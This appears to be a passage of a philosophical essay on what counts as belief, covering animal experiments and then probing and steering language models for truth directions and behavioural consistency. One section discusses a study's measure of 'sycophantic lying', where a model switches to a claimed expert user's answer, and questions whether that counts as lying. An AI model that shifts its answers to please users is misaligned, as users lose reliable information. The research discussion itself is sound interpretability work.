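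Experimenters can also keep the value of a reward the same and change whether an action makes the reward more likely. In 1980 L. J. Hammond rewarded thirsty rats with water for pressing a lever, then began to give them water just as often when they did not press. The rats pressed much less. Their pressing therefore depended on whether it affected how often they got water, which is some evidence that the state behind it tracks a fact about the lever.

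Practice changes the result. In a follow-up published in 1982, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Devaluation reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second. The overtrained rats still disliked the food, but they kept pressing for pellets they would no longer eat, like the man who flicks the light switch during a power cut. So the same movement can depend on a representation of its outcome in one rat and not in another, and we can't tell which by watching them press. It is less clear how much practice produces a habit. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had tried five times to make people insensitive to devaluation through long training, and failed each time.

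The leading explanation without belief is that the lever reminds the rat of the pellets, so once the pellets disgust it, the lever does too, and the rat keeps away. Giving rats one food without a lever press in the same box only partly addresses this. The box should remind them of both foods, but only the food they worked for came just after they touched the lever, so the lever could still remind them more of that food. Dickinson and colleagues tested the explanation in 1996 with a pole that rats could push left for one food or right for another. When the researchers devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. A general dislike of the pole cannot explain this, because both foods came from the same pole.

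A subtler possibility is that the thought of pushing left merely brings the food to mind, and the disgust that follows stops the rat. Such an association does not represent whether pushing left produces the food or prevents it, and some animals do seem insensitive to that difference. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food bowl that moved away twice as fast as they walked towards it and came to them if they walked away. The chicks kept chasing it. Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson concluded in 1990 that a chick's approach to food may not be guided by any belief about its effects. Rats are more sensitive to the effects of their actions, since Hammond's rats responded to the difference that pressing made. The state that controls a moderately trained rat's pressing carries information about what pressing does and combines with what the rat currently wants, so it meets a modest version of action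 guidance. These experiments do not show that the rat can use the information for much else.

### Scrub jays and rotten worms

Scrub jays hide food and recover it days later, so they have to keep information while doing other things. In *Episodic-like Memory During Cache Recovery by Scrub Jays* (1998), Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested what information they keep. Jays prefer wax-moth larvae to peanuts, but the larvae rot and peanuts don't. Each jay hid one food in one side of a sand-filled tray and, 120 hours later, the other food in the other side. Four hours after that, it could search the tray. In some trials the larvae had been there for 4 hours and the peanuts for 124, and in others the reverse.

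Jays that had learned that worms rot searched mainly for worms four hours after storing them, but mainly for peanuts after 124 hours. Clayton and Dickinson removed the food and put in fresh sand before the test, so the birds were not following a smell. A second group had never found a rotten worm, because the experimenters had always replaced old worms with fresh ones. These birds searched for the worms in both cases, so the first group's switch to peanuts wasn't simply a failure to remember where they had put the worms five days earlier.

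But the first group could have followed a simpler rule. In both kinds of trial, the correct side was the one where the bird had hidden food most recently. A jay that had learned to search there would have succeeded without remembering what it had hidden.

A later experiment, by Clayton, Kara Yu and Dickinson in 2003, makes this explanation less likely. Their jays had learned how long crickets stay fresh. After the birds had hidden crickets and peanuts, the experimenters let them discover from other crickets that crickets were now spoiling sooner. The jays then searched for peanuts after a delay at which they had previously preferred crickets. The order in which they had hidden the foods had not changed, so recency can't explain the switch. Perhaps the jays had no concept of a rate of decay and had merely come to dislike crickets, as the rats had come to dislike their pellets. Even so, they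 needed to remember where the crickets were in order to avoid them, and they used that memory in a way they had no reason to foresee when they formed it.

### Chimpanzees and counter-evidence

The jays had to remember a fact and learn something new about food, but they didn't have to decide between conflicting evidence about the same fact. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, studied how chimpanzees handle such conflicts. They ran a series of experiments at a sanctuary in Uganda, each with 15 to 23 chimpanzees.

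In the first two experiments, an experimenter hid food in one of two places. A chimpanzee got a clue pointing to one place and chose, then got a clue pointing to the other and chose again. One clue was stronger than the other. For example, the animal might see the food in one box and only hear something rattle in the other. The order of the clues makes the test informative, because an animal that always follows the latest clue will switch in either order, and one that sticks to its first choice will never switch. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, reports that the 15 chimpanzees were significantly more likely to switch when the weak clue came first (χ² = 14.03 in the first experiment and 20.52 in the second). If the order had made no difference, chance would produce results this uneven less than one time in a thousand. According to Nautilus'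 *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025), rational choices were two or three times as common as others across the experiments.

The simplest explanation is that each clue attracts the animal with a fixed strength, and the sight of food attracts it more than a rattle. Such an animal would not need to form a belief about where the food is. The later experiments give some evidence against this explanation. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes one in which the experimenter either repeated a weak clue, for instance by shaking the same box twice, or gave a new one, such as the sound of a second piece of food dropping in. The chimpanzees were more likely to change their minds after the new clue. This makes sense if they were using the clues as evidence, since a second shake adds little information to the first. But an animal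 might also respond less to a repeated sound just because it has gotten used to it.

The last experiment is harder to dismiss. After a chimpanzee had chosen a box because it rattled, the experimenter took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. Neither is food, so a chimpanzee that was merely put off by finding rubbish should have reacted the same way to both. In a visual version, the animal chose a box because it saw food through blurry glass, and then saw either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a transparent screen. In both versions, the 22 chimpanzees switched boxes more often when the new information explained away the old clue (χ² = 16.27), and the size of the effect did not differ detectably between the two versions.

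Philosophers call the stone an undermining defeater because it removes a reason for thinking there is food in the box without giving a reason for thinking there is none. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, give the example of someone who sees apples in the cupboard and then learns that her morning coffee contained a hallucinogenic pill. Finding the cupboard empty would be an overriding defeater, since it would show directly that there are no apples. Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, argue that giving up a belief because its source is unreliable requires identifying the evidence and judging it misleading. Schleihauf and colleagues likewise conclude that chimpanzees evaluate evidence by thinking about their own thinking.

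This conclusion goes beyond the evidence from the stone. A chimpanzee could reason that a stone was in the box and that stones rattle, and so stop expecting food, without thinking about its evidence as evidence. Which account is right hardly matters for the question of belief, because on both accounts the animal's expectation depends on how it explains a noise and weakens when a better explanation is available.

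We should not demand more, because two-year-olds have failed a more demanding test and nobody would conclude that they have no beliefs. Blakey and colleagues tested 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. A reliable informant always indicated the screen hiding a reward, and an unreliable one was right half the time. Each informant switched gestures twice, so that subjects could learn to distrust the person and not just the gesture. None of the groups followed the reliable informant more than the unreliable one, although all three followed both informants less as the trials went on.

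Other work suggests that apes register how sure they are. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose a cup and then offered to swap it for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees accepted the swap more often when they had not seen where the food went. This is close to the choice between a sure dinner and a gamble in Ramsey's procedure, but it shows only that the animals were less confident in one case than in the other. O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022), in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, found that apes looked for more information after new evidence contradicted their choice of the larger reward. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, lenses made the rewards look bigger or smaller when viewed from a second side, and apes and five-year-olds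 then peeked into the boxes from above, while three-year-olds did not.

The evidence about social information is mixed. In the same study, chimpanzees ignored a partner who disagreed with them. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports a newer experiment in which 22 chimpanzees changed their choice more often when a competitor had evidence and they had none than when the roles were reversed. The statistical support is much weaker here (p = 0.043), so it would be good to replicate this result.

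### Honeybees

Peter Carruthers argues in *On Being Simple Minded* (2004) that even honeybees have beliefs and desires. A bee that finds nectar can fly straight home and perform a dance whose angle indicates the nectar's direction relative to the sun and whose duration indicates its distance. The bee can use the same information to return to the flowers or to tell other bees about them, depending on its current goal. Bees that follow the dance can use the information too. Carruthers thinks this shows that bees have separate states for how things are and for what they want, and that the two combine to produce behaviour. Starzak and Newen note that he requires beliefs to be fully decoupled from motivation, whereas they think states can be more or less belief-like. On their view, a bee's state could be partly belief-like, since it serves several purposes but all of them concern getting to places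 or telling other bees about them.

Critics reply that simpler mechanisms may explain what bees do. Randolf Menzel and colleagues reported in 2005 that bees released at an unexpected place could fly straight home after some searching, which suggests that they have something like a map. Holk Cruse and Rüdiger Wehner showed in 2011 that a computer model could reproduce much of this behaviour by storing separate directions and landmark memories, without combining them into a map. Such a system would still hold information about places and use it according to its needs, so the result weakens the case for a map more than it weakens Carruthers's view.

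He also relied on an observation about how bees treat what they learn from other bees. James and Carol Gould trained bees to visit a feeder on a boat in the middle of a lake. When these bees danced in the hive, hardly any others came to the boat. Others did come when the boat was close to the far shore. The Goulds suggested that bees compare a dance with what they remember of the landscape and reject it if it points to a place where flowers can't grow. If so, bees would be weighing new information against old, as the chimpanzees seem to.

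Margaret Wray and colleagues tested this in *Honeybees Do Not Reject Dances for "Implausible" Locations* (2008) and found no sign that bees respond less to dances for a feeder on the water than to dances for one on land. This result removes the best evidence that bees check a dance before acting on it. It does not affect the argument from the many uses of a bee's information about nectar, because a creature can believe what it is told without checking. But the case for belief in bees now rests much more on how their states guide action than on how they respond to conflicting evidence.

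## Looking for beliefs inside a language model

Researchers can record every number a language model computes, whereas with scrub jays they have to infer what a bird remembers from where it searches. But they still have to find out what the numbers mean. Their most common tool for this is a probe, a small separate model that they train to predict some property from the network's activations.

### Training a probe

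To train a probe for truth, researchers collect sentences they can label true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom". They run each sentence through the language model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token, the only one whose activations can reflect the whole sentence. The probe receives only these activations and returns a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe, but not the language model, to bring this number close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the method to scanning someone's brain while she considers a claim and inferring from the scan alone whether she thinks it is true.

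The simplest probes are linear:

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations for a sentence, μ is the average of these lists over the training sentences, and w is a list of weights that the probe learns. We multiply each number in h − μ by its weight and add up the results, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Real layers have thousands of activations, but suppose a layer had only two, with weights 2 and −1. If a sentence's activations are 1.5 and 1 above average, the total is 3 − 1 = 2, and the probe returns about 0.88. If the first is 1 below average and the second is 0.5 above, the total is −2 − 0.5 = −2.5, and the probe returns about 0.08. Researchers call w a truth direction because the probe's result depends only on how far the activations lie along it.

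A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups of sentences. To test whether the probe itself was producing this separation, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced a language model's learned parameters with random ones. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random network and 1.0 on the trained one, which is evidence that the separation came from the language model's training rather than from the probe. The result doesn't show whether the separation is between truth and falsehood, or whether the model uses it.

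### Sentences with "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 sentences covering six topics. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training, to see whether it had learned something more general than facts about animals or cities. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment that year with LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta with 60 layers, and again got good results. They then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these sentences were true, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

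| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| 60 | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |

Each number is the proportion of sentences that the probes classified correctly. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the original topics, including the positive versions of the test sentences, and on 550 negated sentences about companies. Even these probes did little better than guessing.

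Since the first probes did worse than guessing, they must have been detecting something that correlated with truth in positive sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. They may have detected whether the things a sentence mentions belong together. For example, the earth, orbiting and the sun belong together in both "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth does not orbit the sun."

Adding negated sentences to the training data would remove this particular problem. But researchers can only train on sentences they can label with confidence, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims in economics. On the sentences that remain, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and commonly believed, or being true and easy to check online. A probe for any of these would do just as well, and if some of the labels are wrong, such a probe might even do better. For example,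 Azaria and Mitchell's data included the statement that humans have five senses, which is common in textbooks but doubtful. If the labels follow the textbooks, a probe that detects what textbooks say will score higher than one that detects truth.

### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed their four standards partly in response to these failures. They apply them to a candidate representation together with the probe that reads it:

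- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the readings are roughly consistent, stay the same when we rephrase a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the representation works across different subjects.
- Use: the model tends to use the representation, as it would use a belief, to determine what it writes.

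Accuracy is a way to check for truth tracking. Coherence mainly serves truth tracking too, because contradictory claims can't all be true, and a state that changes with the wording of a sentence isn't tracking the fact the sentence states. The use standard is the requirement that beliefs guide action. All four standards can be met to different degrees.

Uniformity does not directly serve either requirement. A model might mark true sentences about cities along one direction and true sentences about numbers along another. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model might track the truth piecemeal and so have beliefs in some sense. But we would not know where to look when it read a sentence about medicine, and one of the main reasons to want a probe is to find out what a model thinks about questions we can't answer ourselves. This is why they call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. Whether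 a model satisfies it also depends on our methods. If we had a theory that predicted which layer and direction to read for each kind of sentence, a model that now looks piecemeal would count as highly uniform.

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is plural. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein match her first condition with accuracy and her second with use. They think the third adds nothing for truth, because anything that marks sentences as true or false could mark one wrongly. But this assumes we already know that the pattern is about truth. If it is about what people commonly believe, marking a popular error as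 "true" is not a mistake. So we can't check for misrepresentation without settling what the pattern represents, which is the same difficulty as with the frog and the pellet.

Testing whether a model uses a representation is also much easier for a plural noun than for a belief. If we change the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should start to predict "is" instead of "are". A belief has no such fixed effect. True beliefs would help both a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, but the two would write very different things.

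### Contrast-Consistent Search

Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to avoid labels altogether. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, starts from pairs of sentences such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". A probe gives a score to each, which we can write p⁺ for the positive sentence and p⁻ for the negated one, and training tries to minimise the average over all pairs of this loss:

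loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises incoherence, which occurs when the probe's probabilities for a claim and its negation don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises it unless one of the two probabilities is close to 0. A probe that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

The loss is computed without truth labels, so a probe can make it very small without detecting truth. Suppose a probe gives 0.97 to every positive sentence and 0.03 to every negated one. The two scores for each pair add up to 1, so the first term of the loss is 0. The second term is 0.03², or 0.0009. But this probe detects only negation, and if half of the positive sentences are true, it is right about truth half the time.

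Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to hide which sentences contained a negation, and reported accuracy of over 80 per cent on many sets of questions. Accuracy was lower, at 62.1 per cent, for the one model in their study with the same basic design as ChatGPT. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to LLaMA 30b, with the same adjustment, their probes had low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate. At the last layer, a probe's average output was 0.968 for positive sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, so it was evidently detecting negation.

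Better ways to hide the negations may exist, but they would not solve the general problem. The probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to 1, so coherence alone can't distinguish being true from being both true and commonly believed.

Even a probe that found truth by this method would not measure credences, because the method's loss, unlike the Brier penalty, rewards exaggeration. If a model's credences in a claim and its negation are 0.6 and 0.4, a probe that outputs those values has a loss of 0.16, while one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001.

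### The unreliable uncle

A probe that was accurate about every sentence could still fail to reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a story about a man who earns money by forecasting share prices. His only source is his uncle, who is nearly always wrong, so when the uncle says a share will rise, the nephew forecasts a fall. The nephew's forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on what his uncle thinks, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, since the uncle buys the shares he expects to rise.

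The nephew is like a probe, which is trained to be accurate and will use any information in the activations that helps. To find out what the uncle believes, we would have to look at the forecasts he acts on.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found something similar in real models. He compared six models that had been through only the first phase of training with versions that developers had trained further to act as assistants. In every model, probes classified negated statements as true or false with almost no errors. But several of the less trained models answered badly when he asked them whether such statements were true, a problem that the further training fixed.

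Laubrock copied activations from one version of a model into the other to find out where the repair took place. From the middle layers on, the repair was in the activations for the words after the statement, where the model prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the activations for the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models he traced. Much of the change was therefore in how the models used information they already had.

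Despite this result, the untrained models may still have used the information. They had learned to continue texts, and a question followed by a blank may have been an unfamiliar task. A test of whether a state guides what a system does has to use tasks that the system can perform.

Laubrock's other experiment is even more like the story of the uncle. He asked models whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers often ranked them the wrong way round. In this experiment, the further training made the answers less accurate on average.

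### Changing the activations

To test more directly whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark calculated the difference between a model's average activations for true statements and for false ones. They then asked the model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, shifted its activations along this difference, and measured the change in the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False". They reported that this could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

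It matters that the method works in both directions, because a large enough disturbance to a network's activations will make its answers worse whatever those activations represent. If shifting a true statement towards "false" leads the model to a worse answer, that is weak evidence by itself. It is stronger evidence if the opposite shift makes the model accept a statement it would have rejected.

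*From Directions to Cones*, a 2025 paper, describes a test of this kind in which a model answers "Yes" or "No" to short factual statements. The experimenters add a direction to the activations when the statement is false, to see if "No" becomes "Yes", and remove the direction when the statement is true, to see if "Yes" becomes "No".

But a direction that merely made the model more likely to say "Yes" would also pass this test. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction for "behavioral factuality" that, in simple settings, biased models towards answering yes to every question. We could check whether a direction represents truth or agreement by asking the model whether each statement is *false*. Adding the direction should now make "No" more likely if it represents truth, but should still make "Yes" more likely if it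 represents agreement.

The other limitation is that judging a sentence true or false is only one effect of a belief. As an illustration, Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test, which they did not run. We tell a model that it is raining, that we don't want to get wet, and that we could bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Normally it recommends the umbrella. We then shift the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If it now recommends the newspaper, which gives some protection, then the state we changed was combining with a goal and other information, as a belief does.

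### Why a truth direction might form

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a truth direction forms because false statements tend to occur together. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than others to add that the earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better.

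They tested the idea in small networks that learned from sequences of two facts. Each sequence had the form subject, attribute, subject, attribute, for example "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. If there are many possible attributes, a network that can tell which kind of sequence it is reading reduces its average loss on the second attribute by

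H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The advantage is 1 bit when half of the sequences are false, and about 0.08 bits when one in a hundred is. Even the smaller advantage was enough for the networks to develop a direction that separated true sequences from false ones. With ρ at 0.99, the networks memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training, and the direction appeared only after about 7,500. At about the same time, the networks became less confident of the correct second attribute after a false first one.

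This is a good example of how truth tracking can serve prediction, but it has two limits. First, the evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text comes from news articles, where two events that annotators had labelled "certainly false" occurred together about twice as often as expected by chance. The label means that the article says the event did not happen, and the article may well be right. Second, what Ravfogel and colleagues call the true attribute in their small networks is the most frequent one, so their experiment cannot show whether a network would learn to detect truth or what people usually write.

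They also tested a full-sized model, Llama3-8B, on sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct answer was about four and a half times lower than after true ones. They then shifted the activations along the truth direction by adding a multiple of the difference between the averages for true and false sentences:

h′ = h + α(μ_T − μ_F)

This shift tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. The model wasn't judging statements here, so its truth direction affects more than the words "True" and "False". But the shift may not have changed what the model took to be true about the person in the sentence. In Ravfogel and colleagues' theory, the model uses the direction to predict whether a text will continue to be accurate, so the shift may have made it continue the text as a reliable author would. Similarly,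 a person who switches from writing satire to writing an encyclopedia makes fewer false statements without changing her beliefs.

### Negation again

Bao and colleagues thought the failures with negation were due to the models, not the probes. They trained probes on positive sentences about six topics and tested them on negated sentences about the same topics. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four for both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five for Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six for the version of that model that Meta trained to follow instructions.

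The trend is interesting, but a probe counted as successful if its AUROC was above 0.5, so it could pass on all six topics and still be wrong about a large share of sentences. In the later models, the type of probe made little difference, which suggests that the remaining failures came from how the models represented the sentences.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on such sentences. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of sentence.

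Plausibly, the early layers register whether Paris and France go together, and the model takes "not" into account only later. If so, a probe at layer 7 reads the model's state before the calculation is finished. This can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layers of LLaMA 30b. It seems more likely that the older model never combined the two pieces of information as well as newer models do.

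### Other subjects

A direction that works on negated sentences may still fail on harder ones. Poulis and colleagues also used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Probes trained on simple facts did badly on these sentences, and probes trained on an easier version with only two cities had an AUROC of 0.57. A probe trained on the five-city sentences themselves reached 0.82. The activations therefore did contain information about whether these sentences were true, but in a different direction, which clearly violates uniformity.

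In arithmetic, probes worked well on sums like "37 + 15 = 52" but did much worse as the number of operations increased. With three operations, true and false statements were hard to separate. The model may have reached the end of the sentence without having worked out the answer. Most people who glance at "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" have no belief about it either until they work it out. Poulis and colleagues did not check what their models would have answered, so we can't tell which sums the models could do.

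In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of truth rather than the difficulty. They used definitions, empirical facts, logical claims, ethical judgements and statements about fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others. This is impressive, but the result for fiction calls for caution, because the sentence about Frodo isn't literally true. Perhaps the model represents the sentence as a claim about the novel, which is how readers understand it. Or perhaps the direction found by the probe marks whatever fits with the model's training texts, which would include both facts about geography and statements about Tolkien's plot.

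The same probes almost completely failed to detect what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. They asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a lie. This assumes that the model still believed its first answer. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so the model may have changed its mind. If it did, it wasn't lying, and a probe for lies should not have detected anything.

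Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work for one subject to those that work for all. Their evidence is that a single probe trained on all their data, including the sycophantic answers, did well everywhere. So a probe that fails on a new subject may have missed a general direction. But a probe that does well everywhere may not have found one, since with enough varied examples it might combine several narrow directions that the model never combines.

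### Other contexts

Some changes of context ought to change what a system believes. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Stefan Schouten and colleagues, who found that adding a premise before a statement can change a probe's result. If the premise bears on the statement, we should expect this change in a system that tracks truth.

Poulis and colleagues put the instruction "Is the following correct?" before each sentence, which gave the model no information about Paris. But the truth directions they then found for simple facts were almost at right angles to the earlier ones in many layers, and the earlier probes did much worse at some layers. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. Perhaps the model stores whether a sentence is true in a different place when it has to report it. That would count against uniformity but not against belief, because a person asked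 to judge a sentence also does something she doesn't do when she only reads it.

Changes over a conversation are more troubling. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, researchers steered models along the "behavioral factuality" direction, both in an empty prompt and after a long conversation. The effects in the two settings were similar for questions about consciousness but opposite for questions about chakras. A researcher who had tested the direction only in an empty prompt would have wrongly predicted its effect on the chakra questions after the conversation. Since the model's parameters are the same throughout, the later layers must respond differently to the same shift depending on the rest of the context.

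### Verdicts and reasoning

The causal evidence is weaker than the evidence from probes. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Most of the directions specific to one subject helped slightly, raising the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5 per cent on average. They did so by making the wrong answer less likely, and had the largest effect where the model already strongly favoured the right one. Ying and colleagues say that such interventions adjust a model's confidence but don't reliably change its answer.

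The general direction made the results slightly worse, lowering the ratio by about 7 per cent. The researchers suggest that it mixes factual information with information about sycophancy, which doesn't help with factual questions. Alternatively, they suggest, general directions may be only combinations of narrower ones, and only the narrower ones may affect what the model writes. In that case the general direction, like the nephew's forecasts, would be accurate and useful to us, but the system would not act on it.

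The interventions affect true-or-false verdicts, the continuation of a sentence and the answers to short questions. None of these requires the model to combine the altered state with a goal or with several other facts, so the experiments have not yet shown that the state is decoupled in the sense used for animals. A truth direction might affect only the last step, when the model chooses between "Paris" and "Rome", and play no part in working out which train to catch. To find out, we would have to change one fact and follow its consequences, as in the umbrella example. Some researchers have approached this question differently, by implanting false facts through further training.

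### What belief is and what we can measure

Herrmann and Levinstein want standards that are useful to people who study models, and this affects what the standards can tell us about belief. One of their standards is accuracy. Suppose a model has learned only from astronomical texts written before Copernicus. Like the astronomers who wrote them, it represents the sun as moving round the earth, but it would give this up if a user described enough new observations. The model would do badly on modern astronomy questions, but its representation of the sun's motion seems as much a belief as theirs.

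They are aware of this problem, and say that requiring only that a model respond reasonably to its evidence might be more appealing philosophically and might suit models with unusual training data. They prefer accuracy because it is easier to test, since nobody knows which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after being trained on most of the good text on the internet. They also argue that true beliefs explain success in a way that merely reasonable ones don't. This second argument is weaker for a language model than for a person, because a model can often predict text well by sharing its writers' mistakes.

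Accuracy is still a good place to start when looking for a model's beliefs. Davidson's interpreter starts with sentences about the rain because he can check them, and Herrmann and Levinstein likewise propose finding a model's true beliefs first and its systematic errors later. But it would be a mistake to treat this method of finding beliefs as a definition of them.

Uniformity is even less plausible as part of a definition. Suppose an engineer takes a model with a single truth direction, reverses it for sentences about animals, and adjusts the later layers to compensate. The model's output stays the same, but the old probe now gets every sentence about animals wrong. The model is less uniform by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, but it would be odd to say that it had lost its beliefs about animals. Human brains may well be less uniform than this, and we attributed beliefs to people long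 before anyone could read anything off a brain scan.

Still, uniformity has some bearing on belief, beyond being convenient for us. To conclude that a vet needs a larger cage, a model has to combine its information about dogs with its information about sizes, and a common format would make this easier. So a uniform representation is some evidence of the integration that separates beliefs from the states in Julesz's subjects. The evidence is indirect, because a linear probe's ability to read both states doesn't show that the model's own later layers can combine them. A probe can also miss a state, because it tests for only one direction at one token, while the model might spread the information over many tokens or store it in a more complicated way.

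Ying and colleagues found that the direction that was easiest to read across subjects didn't help the model answer, and that most of the directions that did help were specific to one subject. A researcher who treated ease of reading as a sign of belief, and so kept only the first direction, would have discarded the ones with better evidence that the model used them.

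## Whether beliefs predict what language models say and do

We can also look for a model's beliefs in what it does. But Goldstein and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that there was much less behavioural evidence about models than about people, since a model on its own only produces text.

Developers have since connected many models to tools for searching files and running programs, and now give the models much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that the task length at which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

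To finish a task of that length, a model usually has to use what it finds out early in many later steps, and one wrong assumption can spoil the result. Completing the task is therefore richer evidence than answering a single question. But we can't tell from a success rate which beliefs, if any, explain the success. The most careful studies of that question still use short written decisions.

### Text as action

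Goldstein and Levinstein thought that a system limited to text could still act. A person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. Some models already controlled robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, could pick out a bag of potato chips from other objects on a counter.

Goldstein and Levinstein also describe a 2024 study in which Mei and colleagues had models play games such as the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers did not change, but it asked for less as responder if it had previously been the proposer. The models may have learned something about the other player's position, as people do when they swap roles, or text about one role may have made generous text about the other more likely.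 Goldstein and Levinstein call this evidence suggestive but not decisive.

They thought the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to models was instability, because a small change in a question's wording can greatly change a model's answer. If a model writes that a bridge is safe when we ask one way and unsafe when we ask another, no belief about the bridge predicts both answers.

They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals, so an agent playing chess in one conversation need not agree with an agent writing poetry in another. The second is that the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its changing answers are lies. Either reply could explain away almost any inconsistency if we used it freely. The first is worth making only if it predicts that a model will be consistent within a conversation,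 and the second only if it predicts which answers will change and in which direction. Goldstein and Levinstein left it open whether models had robust dispositions to act, and called for research on how stable their behaviour is across prompts.

### Sixteen answers and one credence

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured this stability. If a model has a credence about something, that credence should affect all its answers about it, whether we ask for a probability, a decision or a bet. So an observer should be able to infer the credence from some answers and use it to predict the others.

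They chose three subjects, with 500 cases in each:

- From survey data on a patient's age, weight, health and habits, the model had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- From the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf, it had to judge whether a particular player was one.
- From a description of a social science experiment, it had to judge which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

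They put 16 separate prompts to each of nine models about every case. Three asked how likely the thing was, as a number, as a range or in words such as "somewhat likely". One asked for a plain decision, for example whether to screen the patient. The other twelve gave the model a rule or a payoff, with four levels in each of three framings:

| Act if the probability is at least | Equivalent bet | Equivalent costs |
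|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | Missing a case is 2 times as bad as a false alarm |
| 20% | Win 4 points or lose 1 | 4 times as bad |
| 10% | Win 9 points or lose 1 | 9 times as bad |
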